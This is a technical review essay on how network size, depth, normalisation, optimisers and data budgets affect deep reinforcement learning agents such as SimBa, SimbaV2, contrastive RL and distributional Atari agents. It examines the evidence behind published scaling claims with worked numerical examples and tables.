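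These gaps combine the effects of design and size, because Lee and colleagues both restructured and enlarged the network. In another agent, TD-MPC2, they matched the parameter counts by replacing only the encoder. The gain on the hard tasks there was 170 points, with 3 seeds.

SimBa's components also depend on one another. Adding residual connections to a plain network raised the average score on the hard tasks by 50 points, and adding layer normalisation raised it by 150. Adding all the components raised it by 550, so testing each one alone would have missed most of the benefit.

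Lee and colleagues attribute the success to a bias towards simple functions, which they measure before training. They feed a grid of 90,000 points to a network with random weights, treat the outputs as a greyscale image, and split the image into waves of different frequencies. The complexity is the average frequency,

c = Σ f̃(k) · k / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. If waves of frequency 1, 2 and 10 had strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the complexity would be 22 / 10 = 2.2. The simplicity score is the average of 1/c over 100 random networks.

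Across 12 architectures with about 4.5 million parameters each, the simplicity score correlated with performance at 0.54, and at 0.79 among those with input normalisation. Removing input normalisation from SimBa went against this pattern, raising its simplicity score but considerably lowering its performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the score does not capture the effect of input normalisation on real observations because it is computed on an evenly spaced grid of inputs. The correlations come from a single model size, so they do not test whether simplicity explains why the lead grows with size.

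### SimbaV2 fixes the length of the weights

Layer normalisation controls the size of a network's features, but the network's weights can still grow. If the weights feeding a normalised layer double, normalisation cancels the effect on the output, but an update of the same size changes the direction of the weights only about half as much. The effective learning rate therefore falls even though the learning rate setting stays the same. In SimBa, the effective learning rate drifted upwards in the early layers during training and downwards in the output layers.

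Largely the same group addressed this in a successor, SimbaV2, described in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). SimbaV2 rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update. It also replaces layer normalisation with dividing a feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Applied directly to observations, this division would make (1, 0) and (2, 0) identical, so SimbaV2 first appends a constant 3 to the normalised observation. After division, the two become about (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83).

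The shortcut becomes a weighted average:

h_next = Norm((1 − α)h + αh̃),

where h̃ is the block's output and α is a learned vector of weights. With two blocks, each weight in α starts at one third, so the original features dominate at first. SimbaV2 normalises after the two paths rejoin, as a Post-Norm block does. An unbroken shortcut is therefore not necessary for good scaling in width, though two blocks are too few to test it in depth.

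SimbaV2 also trains its critic to predict a distribution of returns, and it rescales rewards to keep the critic's targets in a steady range.

To compare sizes, the team tested critic widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, which ranged from 0.3 to 17.8 million parameters, and kept the actor the same size. On the seven hard DeepMind tasks, both SimBa and SimbaV2 improved with size. On five tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, the two designs performed similarly at 0.3 million parameters. SimBa then levelled off, while SimbaV2 kept improving.

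The HumanoidBench result is better evidence of a growing benefit than the comparisons with plain networks, because the older design levelled off without collapsing. But Lee and colleagues describe a growing lead on only one of the two sets of tasks. The comparison also changes the normalisation, shortcut, loss function and reward scaling together, so it does not show which of them helped larger critics.

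They did separate these changes when they varied the update-to-data ratio, the number of updates per environment step. A version with the new loss and reward scaling but without the new normalisation failed to improve at high ratios, which suggests that the normalisation matters there.

Lee and colleagues report scores for all 57 tasks, which allow a rough test of whether the lead grows with the number of updates.

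| Update-to-data ratio | SimBa | SimbaV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 ± 0.028 | 0.892 ± 0.032 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 0.818 ± 0.043 | 0.911 ± 0.044 | 0.093 |

The gap shrinks by 0.019. If the four averages are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about −0.09 to +0.06, which is compatible with modest growth, modest shrinkage or no change. In the team's charts for the hard tasks, SimBa levels off at low ratios while SimbaV2 improves smoothly, which suggests that SimbaV2's lead grows. But SimBa also kept improving when the team periodically reset its weights, whereas resets slightly harmed SimbaV2. Whether the lead grows therefore depends partly on whether SimBa is given resets, a standard remedy.

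### Badly designed or badly optimised?

A large plain network may fail because its design is unsuitable or because the optimiser cannot train it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues changed the design and the optimiser separately in an Atari agent, PQN, using networks from 2.39 to 80.15 million parameters. PQN already has layer normalisation, but its deeper versions still collapsed. Their gradients fell to almost zero, as did the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The optimiser then had little information about which way to move the weights.

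The team prevented the collapse by adding shortcuts from the encoder, without changing the optimiser. In a second test, they kept the plain network and replaced the RAdam optimiser with Kron.

RAdam adjusts the step for each weight separately. Kron also takes into account how weights affect the loss in combination. It approximates the update

θ ← θ − ηH⁻¹g,

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, g for the gradient and H for a matrix describing the curvature. Suppose one direction has a gradient of 10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.1. Simple gradient descent would move 1,000 times as far in the first direction. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 in both, so the shallow direction also makes progress. The full matrix would have an entry for every pair of weights, which is why Kron approximates it with much smaller matrices.

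The deep plain networks no longer collapsed when trained with Kron, so they could learn at those sizes, and much of their earlier failure came from the optimiser. A gap measured only with RAdam therefore overstates how much a large network needs shortcuts. A fairer test would train both designs with both optimisers at every size and check how much of the growing gap remains with Kron.

The best evidence that the remedies are useful together comes from combining shortcuts with Kron. Across 57 Atari games with 3 seeds, the agent with both changes beat the original in 90 per cent of the games, with a median improvement of 83 per cent. This comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

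A small implementation detail can also make a design fail. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its mean and spread over a batch of examples. Earlier studies found that it harmed Atari agents. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traces this harm to stored averages from earlier batches, which become outdated as the agent learns.

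In C51, a value-based agent that learns a distribution of returns, batch normalisation with stored averages gave a final score 28 per cent below that of the unnormalised agent. Using the current batch's statistics to calculate the critic's targets raised the score to 47 per cent above the unnormalised agent's, over 26 games with 3 seeds each. In PQN, batch normalisation with this correction finished with an IQM of 4.59, compared with 4.14 for layer normalisation, over the same games with 10 seeds. These tests kept network size fixed, but they show that a published failure may be weak evidence against the design itself.

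It is not yet known whether Kron would improve the plain critics that BRO and SimBa outscored. Those critics learned from stored experience in control tasks and greatly overestimated values, which is a different symptom from the vanishing gradients in PQN.

### When data are plentiful

FlashSAC, a 2026 agent for robot control, trains in fast simulators and uses an idea similar to SimbaV2's. It collects experience from many simulations in parallel and makes few updates per step of experience. After every update, it rescales the columns of its weight matrices to a fixed length. Its residual blocks also contain batch normalisation.

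In *WarpSAC* (August 2026), Wu, Tang and colleagues used FlashSAC as their baseline and asked when its safeguards are worth keeping. They switched off weight rescaling but kept the other normalisation layers. The main size comparison used four MuJoCo Playground tasks in which two humanoid robots, the G1 and the T1, walk on flat or rough ground. The agents had one or two residual blocks in both the actor and the critic, and each trained for 50 million steps across 1,024 parallel simulations, with 5 seeds.

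With one block, switching off the rescaling clearly raised scores for the G1 on flat ground and the T1 on rough ground. With two blocks, the difference was smaller, though the version without rescaling still scored about as well or better on all four tasks. Wu and colleagues show these scores as bars without printed values and do not report a test of whether the difference shrank between one block and two.

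This is evidence against using the rescaling everywhere, but it doesn't contradict the claim that its benefit grows with size. Suppose, with invented scores, that adding a second block raises the score from 20 to 34 for agents with rescaling and from 30 to 36 for agents without it. Rescaling then lowers the score by 10 at the smaller size but by only 2 at the larger one, so its interaction with scale is +8.

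The proposed reason involves how sharply a network's output can change. In a simple network with activations such as ReLU, limiting the weights also limits the slope:

slope of the whole network ≤ c₁ × c₂ × … × c_L,

where c₁ to c_L are the limits on the sizes of the weight matrices. When the stored experience covers few situations, this keeps the critic from giving extreme values to actions it has rarely seen. When it covers many situations, there is less need for protection, and the limit mainly stops the critic from fitting the data. A small network is already restricted in what it can represent, so an extra restriction costs it more.

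Wu and colleagues offer the theory as an interpretation, not a proof. The simple bound does not directly describe FlashSAC's networks, because they also contain shortcuts and batch normalisation. A score ceiling could also narrow the gap. Returns on these tasks level off at around 40 after long training, so two-block agents near that level would have little room to differ.

The rescaling looked more useful with less data. In single simulations with a million steps, Wu and colleagues compared two-block agents on four representative tasks, again with 5 seeds. The version with rescaling finished highest on three tasks, and the version without it was slightly ahead on Humanoid-v4.

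Wu and colleagues report that WarpSAC's average performance over training was 23.1 per cent higher overall than FlashSAC's on 14 parallel tasks. WarpSAC also draws recent experience more often and uses one critic instead of two, so this gain does not measure the effect of normalisation alone.

Drawing recent experience more often helped small networks most. With one block and a single simulation, it raised the score from 210 to 467 on Humanoid Run and from 627 to 924 on Humanoid Walk. With more blocks, its lead narrowed on tasks where scores were already near their limit but remained visible on harder ones. BRO's extra training techniques also helped smaller critics most.

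### How often each step is used

Multiplying the batch size by the number of updates per step gives the average number of times an agent trains on each step of experience, which is a rough measure of data supply. SimBa and SimbaV2 draw 256 examples per update and make two updates per step, so they use each step about 512 times. The parallel WarpSAC agents use each step only about four times.

| Comparison | Part enlarged | Parameters | Uses of each step | Effect of size on the gap |
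|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBa against a plain network | Actor and critic | 0.1M to 17M | About 512 | Widens as SimBa improves and the plain network gets worse |
| SimbaV2 against SimBa | Critic | 0.3M to 17.8M | About 512 | Widens on HumanoidBench as SimBa levels off |
| Weight rescaling on or off, parallel simulation | Actor and critic | About 0.6M to 1.1M per critic | About 4 | Disadvantage of rescaling shrinks |

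WarpSAC's single-simulation agents used each step about 500 times, so the rescaling did better where agents reused their data heavily. This fits the explanation of Wu and colleagues, but the parallel agents also trained on different tasks, with larger batches and lower numerical precision. They made only about 97,000 updates, compared with nearly a million in the single simulations, so their weights had less time to grow. An experiment that varied only the number of parallel simulations, with the same tasks and number of updates, would separate the effect of data supply from these other differences.

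The two tests also barely overlap in model size. The two critics in the parallel test have about 0.6 and 1.1 million parameters, near the bottom of the range tested for SimbaV2. On HumanoidBench, SimbaV2 had little advantage over SimBa at 0.3 million parameters, and its lead appeared only in larger critics. Fixing the length of the weights may therefore hurt small networks and help large ones, even with plentiful data. Testing this would require parallel simulation with critics of 5 to 20 million parameters.

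Plentiful data may not remove the need for shortcut connections or a better optimiser. PQN learns from fresh experience without a replay buffer, but its deep plain networks still collapsed.

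## Networks up to 1,024 layers deep in goal-reaching tasks

The control agents that scaled best, such as SimBa, gained more from width than from depth. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues instead made their networks deeper and reported large gains. They also used a different training objective, contrastive RL, and most of the standard algorithms they tested did not benefit from the extra layers.

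### Picking out the right future

Contrastive RL trains an agent to reach goals, such as a spot in a maze, without a reward function. Its critic learns by classification. Each training example pairs a state s and an action a with a goal g that the agent reached later in the same run. The critic must pick out this goal from among goals taken from other runs.

One encoder turns the state and action into a vector, and another turns the goal into a vector of the same length. The score f is higher when the two vectors are closer together. The loss for one example is

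loss = −log[exp(f(s, a, g)) / Σ_j exp(f(s, a, g_j))],

where the sum covers the right goal and all the wrong ones. Suppose the right goal scores −1 and two wrong ones score −2 and −4. The critic then gives the right goal a probability of about 0.71, and the loss is 0.35. With enough training, a high score means that the action makes the goal more likely than usual. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly for its current goal.

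The critic learns from correct answers based on what the agent did, rather than from its own later estimates as in TD learning. Its targets therefore don't shift when its estimates change, although the data still change as the agent improves.

### Ten tasks, from 4 layers to 64

Each residual block has a shortcut around four dense layers, each followed by layer normalisation and a Swish activation, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Wang and colleagues count depth in dense layers, so a 4-layer network has one block and a 1,024-layer network has 256. In the main experiments, they deepened the actor and both of the critic's encoders together.

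The tasks are simulations in which a robot arm moves objects, a four-legged "ant" crosses mazes, or a humanoid heads for a target, sometimes through a maze. The score is how many of 1,000 steps the agent spends near the goal. The team trained networks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers with 5 seeds.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio | Gain in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 | 181 |
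| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 | 454 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 | 239 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 | 275 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 | 60 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 | 380 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 | 172 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 | 636 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 | 156 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 | 59 |

Depth helped on every task, which is much broader evidence than a comparison on two tasks. The paper's headline improvements range from 2-fold to 50-fold, but the tasks rank very differently when improvement is measured as the gain in steps instead of as a ratio. Humanoid Big Maze has the largest ratio but the smallest gain in steps, while Arm Push Easy has one of the smallest ratios but the second-largest gain, after Humanoid.

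The ratio of 1,051 comes from dividing by a score close to zero. The 4-layer agent scored 0.06, which means it spent about one step near the goal in every 17 episodes. Raising or lowering that score by its margin of error, 0.04, would change the ratio to about 600 or 3,000, but the gain would still be about 59 steps per episode. Even the 64-layer agent spent 94 per cent of its time away from the goal.

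### Jumps at particular depths

On many tasks, the score changed little at first as the network deepened, then jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. On the Humanoid task, 4-layer agents fell over or threw themselves at the target, and agents first walked upright at 16 layers.

Jumps in performance make it risky to extrapolate from two network sizes. Suppose an agent scores 10, 15, 300 and 330 with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers (invented figures). Someone who tested only 4 and 8 layers would see a gain of 5 points per doubling and predict a score of 25 at 32 layers, missing almost all of the improvement. Someone who tested only 8 and 16 layers would see a gain of 285 and predict 585, which is far too high.

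Comparisons between two designs are also less reliable, because performance may jump at a different depth for each. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict when the agent will reach the goal. On Arm Push Easy, this survival agent spent about 800 steps at the goal with only 4 layers, while the contrastive agent spent 308 and needed 16 layers to perform comparably. The survival agent had already reached its plateau at 4 layers, the smallest size, so it led by roughly 490 steps at that depth but by little at 16.

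The choice of score can also affect whether depth seems to help. The survival agent's first version learned only to reach the goal, not to stay there. As its depth increased from 4 layers to 32, the share of Humanoid episodes in which it reached the goal rose from below 40 per cent to 100 per cent. But its time at the goal was negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the goal and fell. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the objective to reward 32 consecutive steps at the goal, both scores rose with depth.

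Two further experiments suggest what deeper networks learn. In a maze where the ant must first move away from the goal, a 4-layer critic's values seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal, regardless of the wall, while a 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on start and goal positions at most 3 units apart, then tested them on longer trips. The 4-layer agent completed only the easiest trip, of 4 units, while the 64-layer agent sometimes completed the hardest, of about 6.

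### Beyond 64 layers

Only the two humanoid mazes were candidates for greater depth, and the paper describes further gains at 256 and 1,024 layers in just one of them, Humanoid U-Maze. The evidence for the depth in the paper's title therefore comes from one task with 3 seeds. At 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded early in training, so the team kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic's encoders.

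With a 256-layer network, the humanoid learned to vault over the maze wall. Every agent in the study ran in a simulator, so it is unclear whether a physical robot could use the same strategy.

Training on Humanoid U-Maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 hours with 64, 74 hours with 256 and 134 hours with 1,024. The comparison holds environment steps fixed, not compute, so the deepest network trained for about 40 times as long as the 4-layer one. The study does not test whether giving the 4-layer network that much training time would have narrowed the gap.

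### Depth against width

The team also widened 4-layer networks to as many as 4,096 units per layer. Wider networks scored higher on all three tasks tested, but on Humanoid an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer beat the widest one.

The networks in this comparison had different numbers of parameters. The paper's text reverses the growth rates, describing parameter count as linear in width and quadratic in depth. The number of weights grows with depth times width squared, so the wide network has about 67 million weights between its hidden layers and the 8-layer network has about 0.5 million.

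d’Oleire Uquillas, in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, an article on a Princeton University blog, writes that depth beats width at a fixed parameter budget. On Humanoid this is a reasonable inference, since the deeper network won with less than a hundredth of the weights and narrower 4-layer networks did worse still. The advantage of depth was smaller on Ant Big Maze and Arm Push Easy. A direct test there could compare 32 layers of 256 units with 8 layers of 512, which both have about 2.1 million weights.

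### Other choices that depend on depth

Larger training batches made little difference to 4-layer networks but helped deeper ones. Batch size therefore interacts with scale, and testing it only on the standard network would have suggested that it hardly matters. In contrastive RL, a larger batch also gives the critic more wrong goals to rule out, which may make the task harder in a way that benefits only deep networks.

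Some of BRO's training techniques, by contrast, helped small critics but not the largest one. Across techniques, benefits do not consistently rise or fall with network size.

Adding SimbaV2's normalisation, which fixes the length of the weights, also seemed to help slightly more at greater depth. It reduced the training needed to reach a score of 400 by 17 per cent with 16 layers and by 25 per cent with 32. Neither figure has an error margin, so the difference could be noise.

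Deepening the actor also helped, whereas in SimBa, enlarging the actor tended to lower scores. The critic's depth mattered more on Arm Push Easy, and the actor's mattered more on Ant Big Maze. On Humanoid, the best results required deepening both. A study that deepened only the critic would have missed much of the benefit on Ant Big Maze.

### The same depth with other objectives

Wang and colleagues also tested deeper networks in several standard algorithms. SAC did not improve beyond 4 layers, and neither did two other TD agents that used hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Two methods that imitate successful past behaviour failed on Humanoid and Ant Big Maze at any depth, although one improved with depth on Arm Push Easy.

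The contrastive agent's advantage over SAC therefore grew with depth, at least partly because the contrastive agent improved. At 64 layers, it beat all the standard agents on 8 of the 10 tasks. SAC stayed ahead on the other two tasks, Humanoid U-Maze and Humanoid Big Maze, even though the contrastive agent's scores there had risen 50-fold and 1,051-fold.

These results suggest that how much a deep residual network helps depends on the training objective. In the large MR.Q critics, trained with TD learning, residual connections prevented the worst collapse but did not make the extra size useful. Residual connections were essential for the gains from depth in contrastive agents.

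The property of the objective that matters is harder to identify. Unlike SAC, contrastive RL uses classification and does not bootstrap. Avoiding bootstrapping can't be enough, because the imitation methods also avoid it and mostly didn't improve with depth. Classification may help, and survival RL, which also uses classification without bootstrapping, did improve with depth. Separating the effects of the two properties would require training a critic by classification on bootstrapped targets, at several depths on these same tasks. Farebrother and colleagues trained such a critic on Atari.

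The amount of data may also matter. The contrastive agents trained for 100 to 400 million steps, with one update on 512 examples every 40 steps, so they used each step about 13 times, compared with about 512 times for SimBa.

The benefit of depth mostly disappeared when the contrastive agent learned from fixed recordings. Going from 4 layers to 64 sharply lowered performance on two of three offline tasks and raised it slightly on the third. Deepening only the critic did not help in preliminary tests either. The team suggests depth may help online partly through exploration, because a better agent reaches new places and so collects more useful data.

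*DeFlow* (2026), using 4 seeds per configuration, likewise found no steady benefit from adding layers to one part of a different offline method. The objective and architecture together therefore do not guarantee a gain from depth.

### Later tests of the deep agent

The most independent check is *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which retrained the contrastive agent in simulations where failures such as falls ended the episode, the ground was more slippery and some of the humanoid's motors were weaker. On Humanoid Goal, the 64-layer agent spent only 22 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

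Li and colleagues traced the problem to how the agent chooses its training examples. It takes goals only from the part of a run before a fall, so a run that ends after 20 steps can count as much as one that lasts 300. Their correction estimates how much of the discounted future survives. For a run with L steps left before a fall, this is

Z = 1 − γᴸ.

With γ = 0.99, Z is about 0.18 for a 20-step run and 0.95 for a 300-step run. Adding the logarithm of the estimated Z to the critic's score steers the actor away from actions that lead to falls. A second change gives short runs less weight in the critic's training.

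The correction raised the 64-layer agent's score on Humanoid Goal from 22 to 266 steps, a gain of 244. In a separate test with 16 layers and 3 seeds, it raised the score from 14 to 297, a gain of 283. The benefit was therefore large at both depths and showed no sign of growing from 16 to 64 layers. Without the correction, the 64-layer agent scored only about 8 steps higher than the 16-layer one. On every task in the depth comparison, a corrected agent with 8 layers matched or beat the original with 64.

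Depth still helped the corrected agent. In the easier ant tasks, the gains often levelled off at 8 to 16 layers. Gains continued to about 64 layers on Humanoid Big Pitfall and to 256, the deepest network tested, on Humanoid U-Maze. These results, from 5 seeds, support the original finding that the hardest tasks benefit from very deep networks, but also suggest that many tasks do not need them.

A better objective or better connections between layers can partly replace depth. 32-layer survival agents clearly outscored 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks, although Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues obtained most of the contrastive results from Wang's team instead of rerunning the agents. *ANCRe* (2026) kept the contrastive objective but made the shortcuts between layers learnable. With these shortcuts, a 16-layer network matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer residual network. Some of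 the benefit measured between 16 and 64 layers may therefore arise because networks with ordinary shortcuts use their depth poorly.

### Does action chunking compound with depth?

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether action chunking, another change to contrastive RL, keeps its advantage in deeper networks. With this change, the critic scores a sequence of actions instead of one, and the actor outputs the whole sequence. In the study's standard 2-layer networks, sequences of three actions raised the average time at the goal by 111 per cent across 11 tasks. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 1,024-layer study.

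Korniak and colleagues compared chunked and ordinary agents with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on Ant Hardest Maze and Humanoid, using 5 seeds. On Ant Hardest Maze, the chunked agent's lead was roughly constant across depths, and the 2-layer chunked agent performed about as well as the 16-layer ordinary one. On Humanoid, the chunked agent matched or beat the ordinary one at every depth. They conclude that the benefit of chunking "compounds" with depth.

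On Ant Hardest Maze, the lead stays constant as depth increases, so the interaction between design and depth is about zero. This contradicts the claim that the benefit "compounds", if that means the lead grows. The benefit does not compound as a ratio either. Suppose the ordinary agent scores 200 with 2 layers and 300 with 16. The 2-layer chunked agent matches the 16-layer ordinary agent at 300, a lead of 100 over the 2-layer ordinary agent. If that lead stays constant, the 16-layer chunked agent scores 400, and the ratio of chunked to ordinary scores falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

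The results do support Korniak and colleagues' weaker claim that extra depth does not replace chunking. An agent can benefit from both, and on Ant Hardest Maze the two gains roughly add up.

The lead on Humanoid persists, but it could be growing, constant or shrinking, because the results appear only in charts, without a test of whether the lead changed. The comparison also stops at 16 layers, the depth at which the humanoid in the original study first walked upright, so it doesn't show how chunking affects agents with much deeper networks.

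## Rankings that reverse when agents get more data

Most comparisons of network size train every agent for the same fixed number of steps, but a different number can change which design does best. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained seven Atari agents at two data budgets, one 500 times the other. Some of the agents that did best at the larger budget were among the weakest at the smaller one.

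### Seven agents at two data budgets

The short test is Atari 100k, in which an agent takes 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action normally lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames per game. The long test runs for 200 million frames, or 50 million actions.

The main contrast is between the dueling architecture, from 2016, and three agents that learn a distribution of returns. A dueling network splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One estimates the value V of the state, and the other gives each action a an advantage A. The estimated return is

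Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′),

where the last term is the largest advantage of any action. If V is 10 and the advantages are 2, 0 and −1, the estimates are 10, 8 and 7. An update that raises V raises all three at once, including the estimates for actions the agent did not try.

Among the distributional agents, C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns. QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With 200 returns per action, it has 3,600 outputs in a game with 18 actions, compared with 18 for DQN. IQN, from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), takes a fraction such as 0.9 as an extra input and outputs the return that 90 per cent of outcomes fall below. Korkmaz describes all three as higher-capacity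 models than the dueling network.

The other agents are plain DQN, Double DQN (which corrects overestimated values) and prioritised replay (which trains more often on surprising experiences). In the table, random play scores 0 per cent and a human player scores 100 per cent.

| Agent | Short test, median | Short test, mean | Long test, median | Long test, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 29.2% | 151% | 373% |
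| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 178% | 701% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 118% | 307% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% | 124% | 434% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% | 211% | 915% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 218% | 1,019% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% | 79% | 228% |

The short-test scores come from Korkmaz, who shows the long runs only as curves. The long-test scores therefore come from the papers that introduced QR-DQN and IQN. Those scores cover 57 games and use the best score each agent reached during training.

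By median, the dueling network and the three distributional agents rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests. The reversal is weaker by mean, because C51 already leads the dueling network by less than one standard error on the short test, so those two do not clearly change places. QR-DQN and IQN still go from well behind the dueling network on the short test to far ahead of it on the longer one.

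The short-test medians may be unreliable. Korkmaz reports standard errors, but the main text does not give the number of seeds. With 26 games, the median depends on the middle two scores, and Agarwal and colleagues found it unreliable on this benchmark when there are few runs. Still, the dueling network's median is more than twice that of any other agent. It also leads at the 20th percentile, with 7.6 per cent against 2.7 per cent for C51, so its advantage extends to games where most agents score poorly.

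The choice of games may explain some of the difference between the tests. Korkmaz notes that the 26 games in the short benchmark are not a random sample. Its creators picked games on which either their own agent, SimPLe, or the older Rainbow agent did well.

### Capacity or settings?

Korkmaz attributes the reversals to capacity, arguing that a richer description of the returns takes more data to learn. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and two actions differ by ε in their average return. An error of ε in one action's distribution can put the actions in the wrong order. Learning a distribution over k possible returns to that accuracy takes about k/ε² samples. For 51 possible returns and a difference of 0.1, that is about 5,100 samples.

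An error of that size can reverse the order, but does not always do so. If an agent estimated the distribution by counting how often each return occurred, the distribution's mean would be the ordinary sample average, which can be accurate long before all 51 probability estimates are.

Plain DQN's scores also count against a simple capacity explanation. QR-DQN uses nearly the same network as DQN but with a much larger output layer, yet its median on the short test is 8.2 per cent against DQN's 4.8. C51 also beats DQN, and IQN has about the same median as DQN and a higher mean. Learning a distribution therefore did not hurt these agents relative to DQN, even with little data. The dueling network may do well on the short test because its shared state value helps when data are scarce.

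Hyperparameters are another possible cause. For the short test, Korkmaz gave the baseline agents the hyperparameters of DrQ, an agent that uses the dueling architecture. Those hyperparameters may have suited the dueling network better than the distributional agents.

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) describes how tuning reversed one ranking on this benchmark. SimPLe outperformed Rainbow when SimPLe's creators introduced the short test of 100,000 actions. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that test, without changing the algorithm, and it outperformed SimPLe. Rainbow learns a distribution of returns in the same way as C51, so this is also an example of a high-capacity agent doing well with little data once its settings are tuned for it.

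Korkmaz makes a stronger case that the wrong baseline can exaggerate a design's benefit. DrQ adds data augmentation (training on altered copies of the game images) to a dueling network. Its creators reported an 82 per cent gain over the retuned Rainbow but did not compare it with the dueling network alone. Korkmaz puts the gain over that network at about 11 per cent. Korkmaz's plain dueling network also scored 15 per cent higher than a later reimplementation of DrQ by Agarwal and colleagues.

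### Why a cruder model can win early

Korkmaz also proves a theorem about a simpler kind of agent, one that estimates returns as a weighted sum of d fixed features. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each. Its regret is the total reward it loses over all K episodes compared with the best possible policy. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, showed that the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is, apart from constants and logarithms,

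H × (d√K + √d · I · K).

The symbol I stands for the inherent Bellman error, the largest error that can remain when the model fits its TD targets as closely as possible.

The term d√K comes from learning d weights from noisy data. Its average per episode is d/√K, which shrinks as K grows. The term √d · I · K comes from approximation error. It adds the same amount in every episode, because more data cannot help a model represent something outside its range. A small, crude model has a small first term and a large second term, so it can perform better early and worse later.

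The theorem has a free parameter ε, unrelated to the earlier one, that controls how different the two models are. Take a larger model with dimension 100 and set ε to 0.5:

- The smaller model has dimension 100^(1 − ε/2) = 100^0.75, or about 32.
- The larger model's approximation error is 100^−(1/2 + 2ε) = 0.001. The smaller model's is 1 / (100^ε × √32), or about 0.018.
- The smaller model has the advantage below 100^(2 + ε) = 10⁵ episodes.
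- The larger model has the advantage above 100^(2 + 4ε) = 10⁸ episodes.

The next table shows both parts of the regret, omitting H, constants and logarithms. In each sum, the first term is the regret from learning and the second is the regret from approximation.

| Episodes | Larger model, dimension 100 | Smaller model, dimension 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 | 3,200 + 1,000 = 4,200 |
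| 10⁵ | 31,600 + 1,000 = 32,600 | 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 |
| 10⁶ | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 | 31,600 + 100,000 = 131,600 |
| 10⁸ | 1 million + 1 million = 2 million | 0.3 million + 10 million = 10.3 million |

If these sums were the actual regrets, the larger model would do better in each new episode from about 140,000 episodes onward, but it would need until about 580,000 to make up for its early losses. Between those two points, the smaller model would still have the higher total reward, even though the larger one would be performing better.

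### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a reversal can happen when the approximation errors are chosen to produce one, but not that deep networks must behave this way. Its models are linear with fixed features, whereas deep networks learn their features, and their parameter count is not the same as d. BBF, for example, did well on a short Atari test despite its much larger network.

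The regret formula also describes the worst case. Zanette and colleagues proved that every algorithm does this badly in at least one environment of a given class, but many could be easier. They left open whether the algorithm that achieves the guarantee can run efficiently.

The theorem also compares the two models on different classes of environments. The small model has low regret in every environment of one class, while the large model has high regret in at least one environment of another. Korkmaz points out that all these environments have the same transitions between states, and so treats them as one environment described by different models. But their rewards can differ, so the theorem does not establish that the models' ranking reverses in any single game.

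Korkmaz also states the smaller model's early advantage for every number of episodes below 10⁵, but the lower bound behind it applies only from about d² episodes, which is 10⁴ here. Between 10⁴ and 10⁵ episodes, the smaller model's guaranteed advantage is only a factor of about 2.4, which the omitted constants and logarithms could easily outweigh. The larger model's later advantage is a factor of 10.

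### Comparing sizes on a fixed data budget

A large network that scores lower than a small one may simply need more data. The final score alone is not enough to distinguish this from the collapses in the large MR.Q critics and the deep PQN agents, but the learning curve helps. If the large network is still improving when training stops and the small one has levelled off, a longer run could change the ranking. If the large network's score has stalled or is falling, more data of the same kind is less likely to help.

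*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* gives more direct evidence that the best model size depends on the budget. In its experiments, the best model size and number of updates per step both followed a power law in the amount of data. Many combinations of the two performed almost equally well, though, so a network somewhat larger or smaller than the best won't necessarily distort a comparison much. Some tasks also needed a larger model for learning to get started, contrary to what the linear theorem would suggest.

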